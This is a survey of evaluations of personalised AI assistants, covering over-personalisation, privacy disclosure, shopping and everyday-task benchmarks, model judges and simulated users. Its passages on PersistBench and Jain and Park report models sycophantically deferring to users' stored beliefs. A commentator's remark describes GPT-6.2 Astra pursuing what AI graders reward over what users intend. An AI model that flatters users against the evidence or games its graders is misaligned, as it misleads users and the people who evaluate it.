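A model that applies an irrelevant preference may not recognize that it is irrelevant, or may recognize this and apply it anyway. To distinguish these explanations, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, gave four open models the same requests and had them label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress", write an answer, or do both in one response. The requests came from RPEval, with Support and Dominate merged into Apply, and from BenchPreS, which tests whether a preference suits the norms of a piece of communication. A fondness for jokes might suit a birthday message but not a letter to the tax office. GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for leakage, meaning how strongly they reflected preferences that they should have left out.

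| Model, on BenchPreS | Correct Suppress labels, labelling only | Correct Suppress labels, labelling then answering | Leakage, answering only | Leakage, labelling then answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 19% | 9.33 | 8.62 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 66% | 9.04 | 6.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 77% | 9.51 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 90% | 9.44 | 1.83 |

Gemma-4-31B could identify almost every preference that it should leave out, yet its answers still included many of them. The instructions may explain part of this gap. The labelling instructions spell out when to suppress a preference, while the answering instructions tell the model to use the stored information and consider what is relevant.

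Jang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with matched instructions. The model always labelled the preferences. The only difference was whether the instructions said that it would afterwards write an answer, output a fixed phrase or do nothing more. For each preference, the researchers calculated a score from the model's probabilities for the two labels:

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

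Announcing that an answer would follow raised the average score by between 1.26 and 5.17 on BenchPreS and by between 0.30 and 1.45 on RPEval, before the model had written any of the answer. Jang and colleagues call this rise an "Apply bias". For Ministral-3-14B on BenchPreS, the rise was 2.44, which would increase a 20% chance of choosing Apply to 74%. The fixed phrase had little effect or lowered the score.

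The models remained about as good at telling relevant preferences from irrelevant ones. The chance that a relevant preference scored higher than an irrelevant one changed by less than 0.07, nearly always within the margin of error. The models behaved as if they had lowered their threshold for applying any preference, relevant or not. In a variant with simpler instructions, Ministral-3-14B wrongly applied 45% of the irrelevant preferences in BenchPreS instead of 21%, and correctly applied 26 percentage points more of the relevant ones. This would look like an improvement on a test that counted only relevant preferences.

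One remedy was to estimate the bias on a fifth of the data and subtract it from the score before the model chose a label. On BenchPreS, this raised Ministral-3-8B's correct Suppress labels from 15% to 71% on the remaining data, and Gemma's from 86% to 95%. The effect on written answers could be much smaller. On the explicit version of RPEval, leakage fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points for three models and did not change for Gemma.

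Another remedy was to have the model label the preferences in a separate step, then give it those labels when it wrote the answer. Leakage on BenchPreS fell to between 1.06 and 3.32, and the answers followed relevant preferences about as well as before or better. On the implicit version of RPEval, leakage was still 4.93 or more. A developer can add this step to any model, whereas subtracting the bias requires access to the model's probabilities. Longer reasoning did not help in the one model Jang and colleagues tested at several settings. The study covers only open models of moderate size, so the bias may be larger or smaller in leading commercial assistants.

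### When memory makes an assistant too agreeable

Personal information can also make an answer less accurate. Suppose an assistant has stored a user's low opinion of index funds, and the user asks how to save for retirement. The user's opinion doesn't change the evidence on index funds, but the assistant may adjust its advice to please them. Researchers can measure this by asking the same model a question with and without the stored information.

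*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) tested how a user's context affects sycophancy, using two weeks of conversations from 38 real users. Models tended to give more overly affirmative answers when they had this context, and memory profiles had the largest effect, with a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when given invented conversations unrelated to the user, so knowledge of the user cannot explain the whole effect. Jain and Park separately measured how closely answers mirrored the user's point of view. Mirroring increased only when the model could infer that view accurately. Users sometimes want mirroring, for example in a letter to a politician that should express their own opinion, but a user who asks whether a treatment works needs the facts.

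*OP-Bench* (2026) also links memory to agreement. It reports that answers written with memory contain more agreeable or deferential expressions, such as "really" and "might". This is a weaker measure, because "might" can equally express honest doubt.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem with two others. It has 200 requests designed to lead the model to agree with a stored belief, 200 designed to lead it to bring in a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life, and 100 for which a memory is useful. Each request comes with 4 to 16 invented memories. The table gives February 2026 failure rates for five of the 18 models.

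| Model | Used an unrelated memory | Deferred to the user's beliefs | Missed a useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of memories and requests that make models fail. Each model also answered the first two kinds of request three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being bad, the failure rate would be 49%. Still, turning memory off substantially reduced the failures caused by agreement, so memory strengthened a tendency the models already had.

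GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 used unrelated memories at fairly similar rates, but GPT-4o missed useful ones 53% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude. GPT-4o may leave out unrelated memories partly because it makes little use of memory at all.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried to filter out irrelevant memories by giving the model only those whose text was similar enough to the request. Raising the required similarity from zero to 60% cut the use of unrelated memories from 50% to 0% on average, and agreement failures from 88% to 14%. But the models then missed useful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. Similarity is a poor guide to relevance because a note about a vegetarian diet closely resembles a request for a restaurant, even when the meal is for someone else. When Feng and colleagues labelled RPEval's preferences by similarity alone, they got only 30% of the Ignore cases right.

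### Telling the wrong person

An irrelevant remark wastes a few seconds in a private chat, but it can't be taken back once it's sent in an email. If a user asks an assistant to arrange two weeks off work for an operation, the employer needs the dates but probably not the diagnosis, while the health insurer may need both. The diagnosis is accurate and closely related to the request in both cases, so whether to include it depends on the recipient.

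In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information given in one setting comes with expectations about where it may go next, and passing it on violates privacy when it breaks those expectations. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, a test called CIMemories applies this theory by checking whether models disclose or withhold 147 personal attributes. PersistBench has no outside recipient and measures only how memories distort the answer the user receives.

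A disclosure test also needs two error rates: the share of necessary facts the assistant omits and the share of unnecessary facts it discloses. Suppose the assistant knows ten facts about the user's operation, and the employer needs three of them. If the assistant's email includes two of those three and one of the other seven, it has omitted a third of what it should include and disclosed a seventh of what it should leave out. Measuring only disclosure would give an empty email a perfect score. The marker also has to read the email itself, because the assistant's report to the user may not mention what it disclosed.

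An average over many emails would also understate the risk. An assistant with an independent 2% chance of revealing the diagnosis in each email would score 98%, but would have a 64% chance of revealing it at least once in 50 emails.

BenchPreS provides some indirect evidence, because it concerns what is appropriate in a particular piece of communication. The four models in Jang and colleagues' study had leakage scores above 9 out of 10 when they answered directly. But a preference out of place in a letter is usually less sensitive than a diagnosis, so the same models might be more careful with medical facts. The privacy scenarios in *Implicit Intelligence* are closer to the real danger because the assistant takes the action itself. In one, for example, it has to forward project emails to a supplier without the internal comments on pricing.

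### Do users want more personalisation?

All these tests rely on someone other than the user to judge when a preference is relevant. The vegetarian in the first example might refuse on principle to pay for anyone's steak, in which case the six vegetarian restaurants were the right answer. Under PersistBench's marking instructions, quoted in *Memadapter* (2026), a memory from another part of the user's life is acceptable only if the answer needs it, it makes the answer materially better or the user asks for it. But a user might enjoy a passing mention of their dog in an answer about tax, even if it meets none of these conditions. People taking the RPEval test matched the official label less often on Ignore cases (86%) than on the others (98–100%), which suggests that irrelevance is the hardest of the three judgements to agree on.

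The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT requests. The same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote both answers in a pair, but only one answer drew on nine of the participant's memories. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use the memories.

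| Instruction | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

On average, these participants did not want stronger personalisation. But even with the strongest instruction, they preferred the personalised answer more than a third of the time, so suppressing memory for everyone would also make many answers worse. Preferences also varied considerably by model. With the middle instruction, participants preferred the answer with memory in 48.1% of pairs from Claude Opus 5 and 30.7% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

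The percentages do not apply to everyday requests, because the researchers showed each participant only the 15 pairs out of 100 in which memory made the largest difference. Some choices may have had little to do with memory, since more headings and greater length best predicted a preference for the personalised answer. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

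The participants could notice when a personal detail was unwelcome, which an automatic judge has to guess. Among the 291 pairs with a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with access to the same memories, chose it 67.2% of the time, and the reward model Skywork chose it 81.1%. A developer who relied on either model to improve an assistant would probably end up with more personalisation than these users wanted.

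## Who decides whether the result was right for this user?

GPT-5.2 preferred answers that drew on a user's memories more often than the users did, so a test's result can depend on who grades it. Evaluators of personal assistants use four main sources to define success.

| Source of the standard | What it measures | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The test's author | Whether the assistant found the preferences the author gave an invented user | A real person in the same position might want something else |
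| The user's recorded choice | Whether the assistant picks what the user picked | The user may have had other reasons for the choice, or liked another option just as much |
| Criteria written by users | Whether the result meets the conditions the writer thought of | The writer may forget a condition, and other users may have different ones |
| A model judge's impression | How well the result seems to suit a description of the user | The judge may reward personal touches the user does not want |

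In most of the tests described so far, the author decides which results are right. The author's answer key cannot be wrong about an invented user, because that user has only the preferences the author supplies. The key may still be unrealistic, and no result within the test will reveal this. The other three sources try to bring in evidence that the author did not invent.

### What the user bought

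*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests shopping assistants using purchases as the standard, because a purchase comes from a real person spending real money. The researchers, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, released the test in July 2026. They collected 5,648 shopping sessions from a platform where people watch videos and livestreams and can also buy products.

Each session starts with a search and ends with a purchase within 30 minutes. The researchers kept a session only if the user searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products, videos or livestreams, and viewed at least nine other products of the same type as the one they bought. These rules select sessions in which the user compared similar products.

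The assistant receives one of the user's searches, the products the user viewed, and access to records from up to 60 days before the session. An early search might be "campus ootd" (short for "outfit of the day"), and a later one "oversized long-sleeve". The assistant ranks five products, and the test records whether the product the user bought is ranked first and whether it is among the five. With about 14 products per session, guessing would put the purchased product first about 7% of the time and in the top five just over a third of the time.

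The table shows how often each model ranked the purchased product first. In the "one prompt" columns, the model received up to 60 selected records at once. In the "with tools" columns, it could also search the user's history and the product details step by step. UniSAR is a conventional shopping model that the researchers trained on past searches and purchases.

| Model | Early search, one prompt | Early search, with tools | Late search, one prompt | Late search, with tools |
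|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.6% | 26.2% | 37.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 24.2% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o | 24.9% | 26.3% | 37.0% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.2% | 24.8% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 25.8% | 34.5% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 23.6% | 26.0% | 34.4% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.7% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.1% | 24.2% | 33.9% | 35.7% |
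| UniSAR | 25.9% | – | 29.2% | – |

The models did better with the late search because the user had said more by then about what they wanted. With the late search, tools added nearly six percentage points for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-4.1, but two points or less for the other five language models. With the early search, tools added no more than 2.4 points for any model. According to Yang and colleagues, the models often misidentified the user's aim in an early search and then looked up the wrong things.

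The choice of alternatives had a far larger effect. When the researchers replaced the products the user had viewed with random ones from the dataset, GPT-5.2's score on the early search rose from 25.6% to 95.9%. A model can find a long-sleeved top among shampoos and snacks without knowing anything about the user. A test with random alternatives therefore mostly measures whether the assistant understands the search, even if the correct answers come from real purchases.

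User history helped the language models surprisingly little. GPT-5.2 scored 23.8% on the early search without any history, and the 60 records added less than two percentage points. UniSAR's score rose from 14.1% to 25.9% with the history, which suggests that the records contain useful evidence. The language models scored higher with the user's own history than with someone else's, so they did use some information specific to that user. When GPT-4.1 used the history to rewrite the early search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's score rose from 24.2% to 26.9%, the best result on early searches.

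All eight language models ranked the purchased product in their top five at least 71% of the time, even with the early search and one prompt. An assistant that offers a shortlist could therefore help many of these shoppers, while one that buys its first choice would usually buy a different product from the one they bought.

### Why a purchase is imperfect evidence

A product the user didn't buy may still have been a good choice. Suppose a user would have been equally happy with three of 14 shirts and bought one of them more or less at random. An assistant that always picks one of the three would satisfy the user every time but match the purchase only a third of the time. GPT-5.2's 25.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often users would have accepted its choice. Even a perfect assistant can't be expected to score 100%, because some users might buy a different product if they repeated the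 session.

Some purchases also reflect the platform more than the user's preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that product ranking, availability and other platform features influence what people buy. A user may buy the third shirt on the page because the platform put it there, or because their favourite was out of stock in their size. An assistant that predicts such a purchase has learned something about the platform, and might steer the user towards the same second-best shirt next time.

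The user also buys the shirt before wearing it. If it shrinks in the first wash or the colour doesn't suit them, the test still counts it as the right answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raised this problem about inferring values from behaviour. It may be worse on a platform that mixes shopping with entertainment, where a livestream can lead someone to buy something they soon regret.

Purchases are even weaker evidence of constraints. A user who rejects a wool jumper may be allergic to wool or may simply have liked the cotton one better, and the record looks the same either way. If every product in a session broke a constraint, the user would probably buy nothing, and the test leaves out sessions without a purchase. It therefore can't show whether an assistant would correctly advise someone to buy nothing.

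The users in the test are also unusually active. To qualify, they had to view at least five products, videos or livestreams on every one of the preceding 30 days. Their histories averaged 187 recorded interactions, including 18 orders. An assistant would have much less history to use for someone who opens the app twice a year to buy a present.

### Criteria written by users

People can explain what a purchase leaves unclear, such as whether they rejected the wool jumper because of an allergy. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI introduced a test that collects such explanations from users. OpenAI's *LifeVal* describes the test as a measure of how well AI helps people complete everyday tasks, including finding childcare, managing money and dealing with government paperwork.

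OpenAI started with surveys of how people spend their time, then removed activities, such as sleeping, that an assistant can't do for them. It next asked a demographically representative group of 3,995 people where they would most like a personal assistant's help, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. About 100 ChatGPT users then wrote the tasks. These users also described the personal context they would give the assistant and wrote the rubrics, according to a CNN report relayed in HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*.

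The large survey shows which subjects matter to people, but a group of about 100 writers set the standard for success. The final test has 169 tasks, fewer than two per writer on average. If each writer worked alone, one person's idea of a good kindergarten may determine whether the assistant passes the task of finding one.

OpenAI required the writers to show that they understood their task. For example, someone proposing a financial planning task should have worked with a financial adviser for several years. This makes the rubric more likely to be correct, but it may also make the writers less like the people who most need help. Someone who has used an adviser for years knows which questions to ask about a pension, while someone opening their first pension may care more about whether they can understand the answer.

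Even an expert writing a rubric about their own life can leave things out, for the same reasons that users leave conditions out of requests. A parent may list fees, opening hours and distance from home, then visit the chosen kindergarten and find that it has no outdoor space. Because the rubric does not mention outdoor space, the assistant gets full marks for a kindergarten this parent would turn down. One remedy is to let writers revise the rubric after seeing several results, although they might then adapt it to those particular results.

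### Scores on LifeVal

A Korean forum post, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), gives overall scores of 49.3% for GPT-5.2, 80.0% for GPT-5.6 and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, all at a high reasoning setting. CNN gives the last figure as 80%. Each model attempted each of the 169 tasks several times, and OpenAI averaged the scores for each task, then averaged across tasks. GPT-5.6 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra at roughly half the estimated cost.

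OpenAI has continued to use the test. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored higher than GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move, 98% on organising volunteers before a flood and 90.4% on planning meals for a parent recently diagnosed with diabetes. A reader cannot tell from these scores whether the meal plan lost points for lacking a shopping list or for including food the parent should avoid.

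The 0.6-point difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra is too small to rank them without more information. If a model's marks have a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of its average over 169 tasks is 25/√169, or about 1.9 points. Both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could be more precise, but that would require the individual marks. The 31-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is far too large for the choice of tasks to explain.

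### A private test that guides development

IT之家 reports that outsiders do not have the full set of tasks, the scoring code, the margins of error or a reproducible leaderboard. 新智元's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026) says that OpenAI released a 16-page paper with the test, so readers may be able to examine some of the method. But without the tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the rubrics are reasonable or run another company's model on the same test. OpenAI was more open with GDPval, its earlier test of professional work, and released 220 of the 1,320 tasks, according to its *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025).

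Keeping some tasks private is reasonable, because models may otherwise learn the answers from the internet during training. But OpenAI itself has used LifeVal during development. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that it has spent the past year using the test to "measure and improve" how its models handle everyday tasks.

Selecting model changes by their scores on the same tasks can inflate the score even if OpenAI never trained a model on those tasks. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to a model, and each makes it better at some everyday tasks and worse at others, with no overall effect. On any set of 169 tasks, a change might raise or lower the average score by about two points, depending on which tasks are in the set. The best of the 20 would then look nearly four points better on average. If the team keeps that change, the gain will persist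 on those 169 tasks but not on other people's tasks. Repeating the process for a year could add several such gains.

Much of the 31-point rise is still probably real improvement. OpenAI says it has also trained its models to use browsers, computers and connected apps, which should help with almost any errand. The size of the improvement outside LifeVal is uncertain, and testing on new tasks from people who had no part in the original would give a better estimate. Comparing OpenAI's model with another company's on the original tasks would favour OpenAI's, since only OpenAI has spent a year making decisions with those tasks in view.

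### More criteria, and disagreement about them

*CL-bench Life*, released in April 2026 by Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, has 405 tasks and 5,348 criteria, about 13 per task. People curated the whole test. The tasks use material such as group conversations, personal archives and traces of behaviour, which *CL-bench Life* (2026) describes as messy and fragmented. For instance, a group chat about a holiday may contain three proposed dates and a decision that someone later reverses.

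Detailed criteria make it easier to see where an assistant went wrong, but a longer list is more likely to include something the user does not care about. If each criterion had an independent 5% chance of being irrelevant to a given user, about half of all tasks with 13 criteria would include at least one irrelevant criterion (1 − 0.95¹³ = 49%). A test that required the assistant to meet every criterion could then fail a result that the user would have been happy with.

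People also disagree about which criteria belong on the list, and a dataset called CoVal records that disagreement. Suppose six out of ten people want an assistant to recommend seeing a doctor about a sore knee, and the other four find that advice patronising. A rubric based on the majority would require the recommendation and penalise the answer the other four prefer. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. For a personal assistant, the split is a reason to find out which answer this user wants. Some disagreements should not be left to the user, though. If the knee is hot and swollen and the user has a fever, the assistant should recommend a doctor even if the user finds it patronising.

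### Rating scales, trained evaluators and pass-or-fail criteria

When a test has no detailed criteria, its designers often ask a model judge to rate the result as a whole. PersonaLens, a test of conversational assistants, uses a rating scale whose top grade goes to assistants that anticipate the user's needs. This distinguishes an attentive assistant from one that only follows instructions. But if two assistants book the right table for Friday and one also orders a taxi home, the judge might grade that one higher even though the user was planning to walk. The score combines whether the result was right with how much the assistant did unasked, and a developer can't separate the two.

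Average ratings can hide a broken constraint. On a scale from 1 to 4, an assistant that earns nine 4s and one 1 averages 3.7, even if the 1 was for serving shellfish to someone with an allergy. An assistant that earns ten 3s averages 3.0.

Another approach is to train a model to mark answers, as HiCUPID does. A trained evaluator can be cheaper than a large general-purpose model, and developers can run the same version for years, which makes scores easier to compare. However, it learns to reproduce the judgements in its training data, even if those were people's guesses about what somebody else would like. It may also be unreliable on kinds of request missing from that data.

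A pass-or-fail criterion leaves less to the judge's taste when it concerns a fact, such as whether a reservation is for five people. A program can sometimes check this by inspecting the final state of a simulated phone. Whether the tone is warm enough can also be judged pass or fail, but the verdict depends on opinion as much as a rating does. For matters of degree, a scale can be more informative because it lets the judge score a slightly too formal tone above a rude one. A test can combine both methods by checking constraints first and rating only the results that pass.

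Yang and colleagues used both model judges and the purchase record, so the judges' ratings can be compared with what users bought. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 rated how well each shopping assistant understood the search, extracted preferences from the history and justified its recommendations. The judges compared the assistant's reasoning with a goal inferred from the user's behaviour during the session. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did well on reasoning about preferences and on recommendation quality. But on early searches with one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the purchased product first less often than any of the other seven language models.

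The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best language model was only 3.5 points and has several possible explanations. Gemini was one of the three judges, so it may have favoured its own way of reasoning. A sound account of what someone likes may also not be enough to predict which of 14 similar shirts they will buy. Yang and colleagues point out that Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 found fewer of the preferences that supported the purchase. They also report checks that support using the ratings to diagnose mistakes. Still, a developer who chose a shopping assistant by these ratings alone might not choose the one that best predicts what people buy.

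Training may widen such gaps. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user intended. This is his impression, not a measurement. If he is right, a model judge would overrate the model on the tasks where it disappoints users.

### When the judge agrees with other people

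Researchers usually check a model judge by having people mark some of the same results. In iPrefBench, for example, the judge and the human markers agreed on 95.7% of the criteria. Such a check shows that the judge applies the rubric much as a person would. But the markers are outsiders with the same rubric and user record as the judge, so they can't tell whether the rubric matches what the user wants.

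Let a be the probability that the judge gives the verdict that the rubric calls for, and r the probability that this verdict matches the user's own. If a result either passes or fails, and the two kinds of error are independent, the judge agrees with the user with probability:

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Suppose a judge applies its rubric correctly 95% of the time, and the rubric matches the user's own pass/fail verdict 70% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge agrees with the user 68% of the time, including the cases where the errors cancel out. A perfect judge would raise this only to 70%, while a rubric that matched the user 90% of the time would raise it to 86%. Once a judge is fairly accurate, improving the rubric will usually help more than improving the judge.

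Outsiders can also agree because they have made the same mistake. Suppose the user's history shows ten dinners at an Italian restaurant. Two markers and a model judge may all conclude that the user likes Italian food, even though a colleague chose the restaurant every time and the user is tired of it. Adding more markers would increase confidence in the conclusion without making it more accurate.

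A better check compares the judge with the person who received the answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study in which 87 people compared answers to their own past requests, allows a rough comparison. In the pairs where participants had a clear preference, GPT-5.2 chose the answer with memory about 22 percentage points more often than they did. If both rates cover the same pairs, GPT-5.2 and the participants agreed on at most about 78% of them. For the reward model Skywork, the gap was 36 points, so agreement was at most 64% under the same assumption. Actual agreement could be much lower, because a model and the participants can choose the answer with memory equally often but in different pairs.

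How to interpret these limits depends on how consistent the participants were. The ten who repeated some comparisons favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. In a simplified model, each person has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. They would then repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a judge that always knew their usual favourite would match only 80% of their choices. A judge that agreed with users 75% of the time would therefore be close to the best possible result, even though judges often reach 95% agreement with outsiders. This estimate is rough because it rests on 75 comparisons and ignores that participants could rate two answers about the same.

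The user is not the best judge of every part of a result. Someone planning meals for a parent with diabetes can say whether the parent will eat lentils but may not notice an error in the carbohydrate count. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users approved of failed bookings because they could not see that the bookings had failed. A restaurant's records can show whether a dinner reservation exists, but only the user can say whether they wanted to eat there.

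## Can simulated users stand in for real people?

Most interactive tests of personal assistants use simulated users. If real people would reply differently, the scores may be a poor guide to how well the assistants would serve them.

### Why researchers simulate users

Simulated users cost much less than real people. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid $5.33 for each conversation between a person and an AI maths tutor, and $6.50 for each one with a writing assistant. Their most realistic simulated users cost 9 and 10 cents per conversation. They later compared 18 assistants on 50 maths problems and 51 documents, which at the same rates would cost about $10,800 with people and under $200 with simulated users. The conversations with people also took more than 20 minutes each.

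A simulated user starts every conversation afresh, so researchers can test each assistant with the same user. By contrast, a person who has already planned a dinner with one assistant comes to the next with a clearer idea of what they want. Simulation also avoids exposing anyone's bank records or medical letters. The designer also chooses the simulated user's preferences, so the test has a known right answer.

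A typical simulated user has four parts. The first is a profile, such as a teacher with two young children. The second is a set of hidden preferences and constraints, such as getting home before the babysitter leaves at ten. The third is a set of rules on what to reveal, such as mentioning the babysitter only if the assistant asks about timing. The fourth is a language model that writes each message based on the other three parts and the conversation so far. Many simulators have no separate instructions on writing style, so the model writes in its usual style.

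### LifeSim

*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, March 2026) simulates a user's daily life as well as their messages. Each user comes from a pool of a million profiles based on Twitter data, and each profile includes a background, personality traits and long-term preferences. The user moves through places taken from real travel records, and the simulator keeps track of the time, location and weather.

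At each point in the simulation, an event that might lead the user to ask for help occurs with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ΔT)), where ΔT is the time since the last such event. The probability therefore starts at one half and rises towards one. If an event occurs, a language model updates the user's belief state, which combines the profile with guesses about what is likely to be happening, given the surroundings and recent events. The simulator then retrieves nine things the user might want, removes any that don't fit the situation and ranks the rest. It picks the one ranked r with probability proportional to e^(−r), so if all nine remain, the top choice has a 63% chance and the second a 23% chance.

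The simulated user remembers what the assistant has said and reacts badly to repetition. Before each reply, the language model infers the user's emotion and decides whether the user would keep talking.

Duan and colleagues used LifeSim to build a test called LifeSim-Eval, which has 1,200 scenarios, made up of ten events for each of 120 users. They separate explicit intentions, which the user states in the current conversation, from implicit ones, which follow from the user's profile, situation or past. For example, a user might ask where to go running after work without mentioning that it is pouring and they hate getting wet. In the single-scenario setting, the assistant has no history but can exchange up to 20 turns with the user. Three model judges score whether it recognised and satisfied each kind of intention.

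| Assistant | Explicit, recognised | Implicit, recognised | Explicit, satisfied | Implicit, satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 80.6 | 59.3 | 75.8 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 73.5 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 52.2 | 76.9 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 52.6 | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.6 | 51.2 | 70.3 | 47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 73.0 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.7 | 41.4 | 60.9 | 35.5 |

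The scores are out of 100. For implicit intentions, the recognition and satisfaction scores are close, which suggests the assistants mostly failed because they did not notice what the user wanted. Duan and colleagues also found that assistants rarely asked clarifying questions, even when the goal was unclear.

In the long-horizon setting, the user reveals preferences in the first scenario and the assistant has to apply them in the last, up to ten events later. Scores on explicit intentions stayed stable as the history grew, but scores on implicit ones fell. Duan and colleagues also had the assistant write a summary of the user's preferences after each scenario. With these summaries, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-14B identified preferences more accurately as the scenarios went on, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B did not.

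The two DeepSeek models lead on implicit intentions, perhaps partly because DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the events and intentions. The right answers may therefore reflect assumptions built into that model about what people want.

Duan and colleagues checked the timing of the events against real location data, but they did not compare the conversations with those of real users. Instead, three people rated 30 conversations on whether the simulated user sounded natural and fitted the profile, and gave average scores above 90 out of 100. These ratings show that the behaviour is plausible, but not that a real person with the same profile would behave that way.

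### Real customers and simulated ones

In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* described direct comparisons of simulated and real users in interactive settings as scarce. Two larger comparisons followed in early 2026, both using τ-bench, a test in which a customer asks an AI agent for something like a flight change or a refund. The agent has to follow company policy, and a program checks the company's records afterwards.

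*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 language models playing the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, at up to 77.8%.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's average success rate can be similar with simulated and real users even when its rates on particular groups of tasks differ widely. They ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. The simulated average on these 18 tasks was 50%. With American participants as customers, the same agent averaged 45.2%, but its success rate at each difficulty level differed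 from the simulated rate by an average of 15.1 percentage points. With these participants, the agent's success rate was 30.8% on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

Some of the first difference may be due to chance. If a task's true success rate is 20%, there is about a one-in-three chance that five runs will all fail, so more simulated runs would probably have produced some successes too. Chance does not explain why people did so much worse on the moderately difficult tasks.

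Seshadri and colleagues also recruited participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and compared American speakers of Standard American English with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
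| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, although the group at 33.4% had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not significant. A test with one standard simulated customer would not reveal that the agent serves some groups worse than others.

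An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, and its success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed the simulator between two versions of an assistant could mistake this difference for an improvement in the assistant.

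### Patient, articulate and sure of what they want

Real customers write less than simulated ones and reveal less in each message. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When asked for their details, the person replied "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wrote "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and confirmed the order number, the item and the refund method in a single message. The person needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o.

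| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
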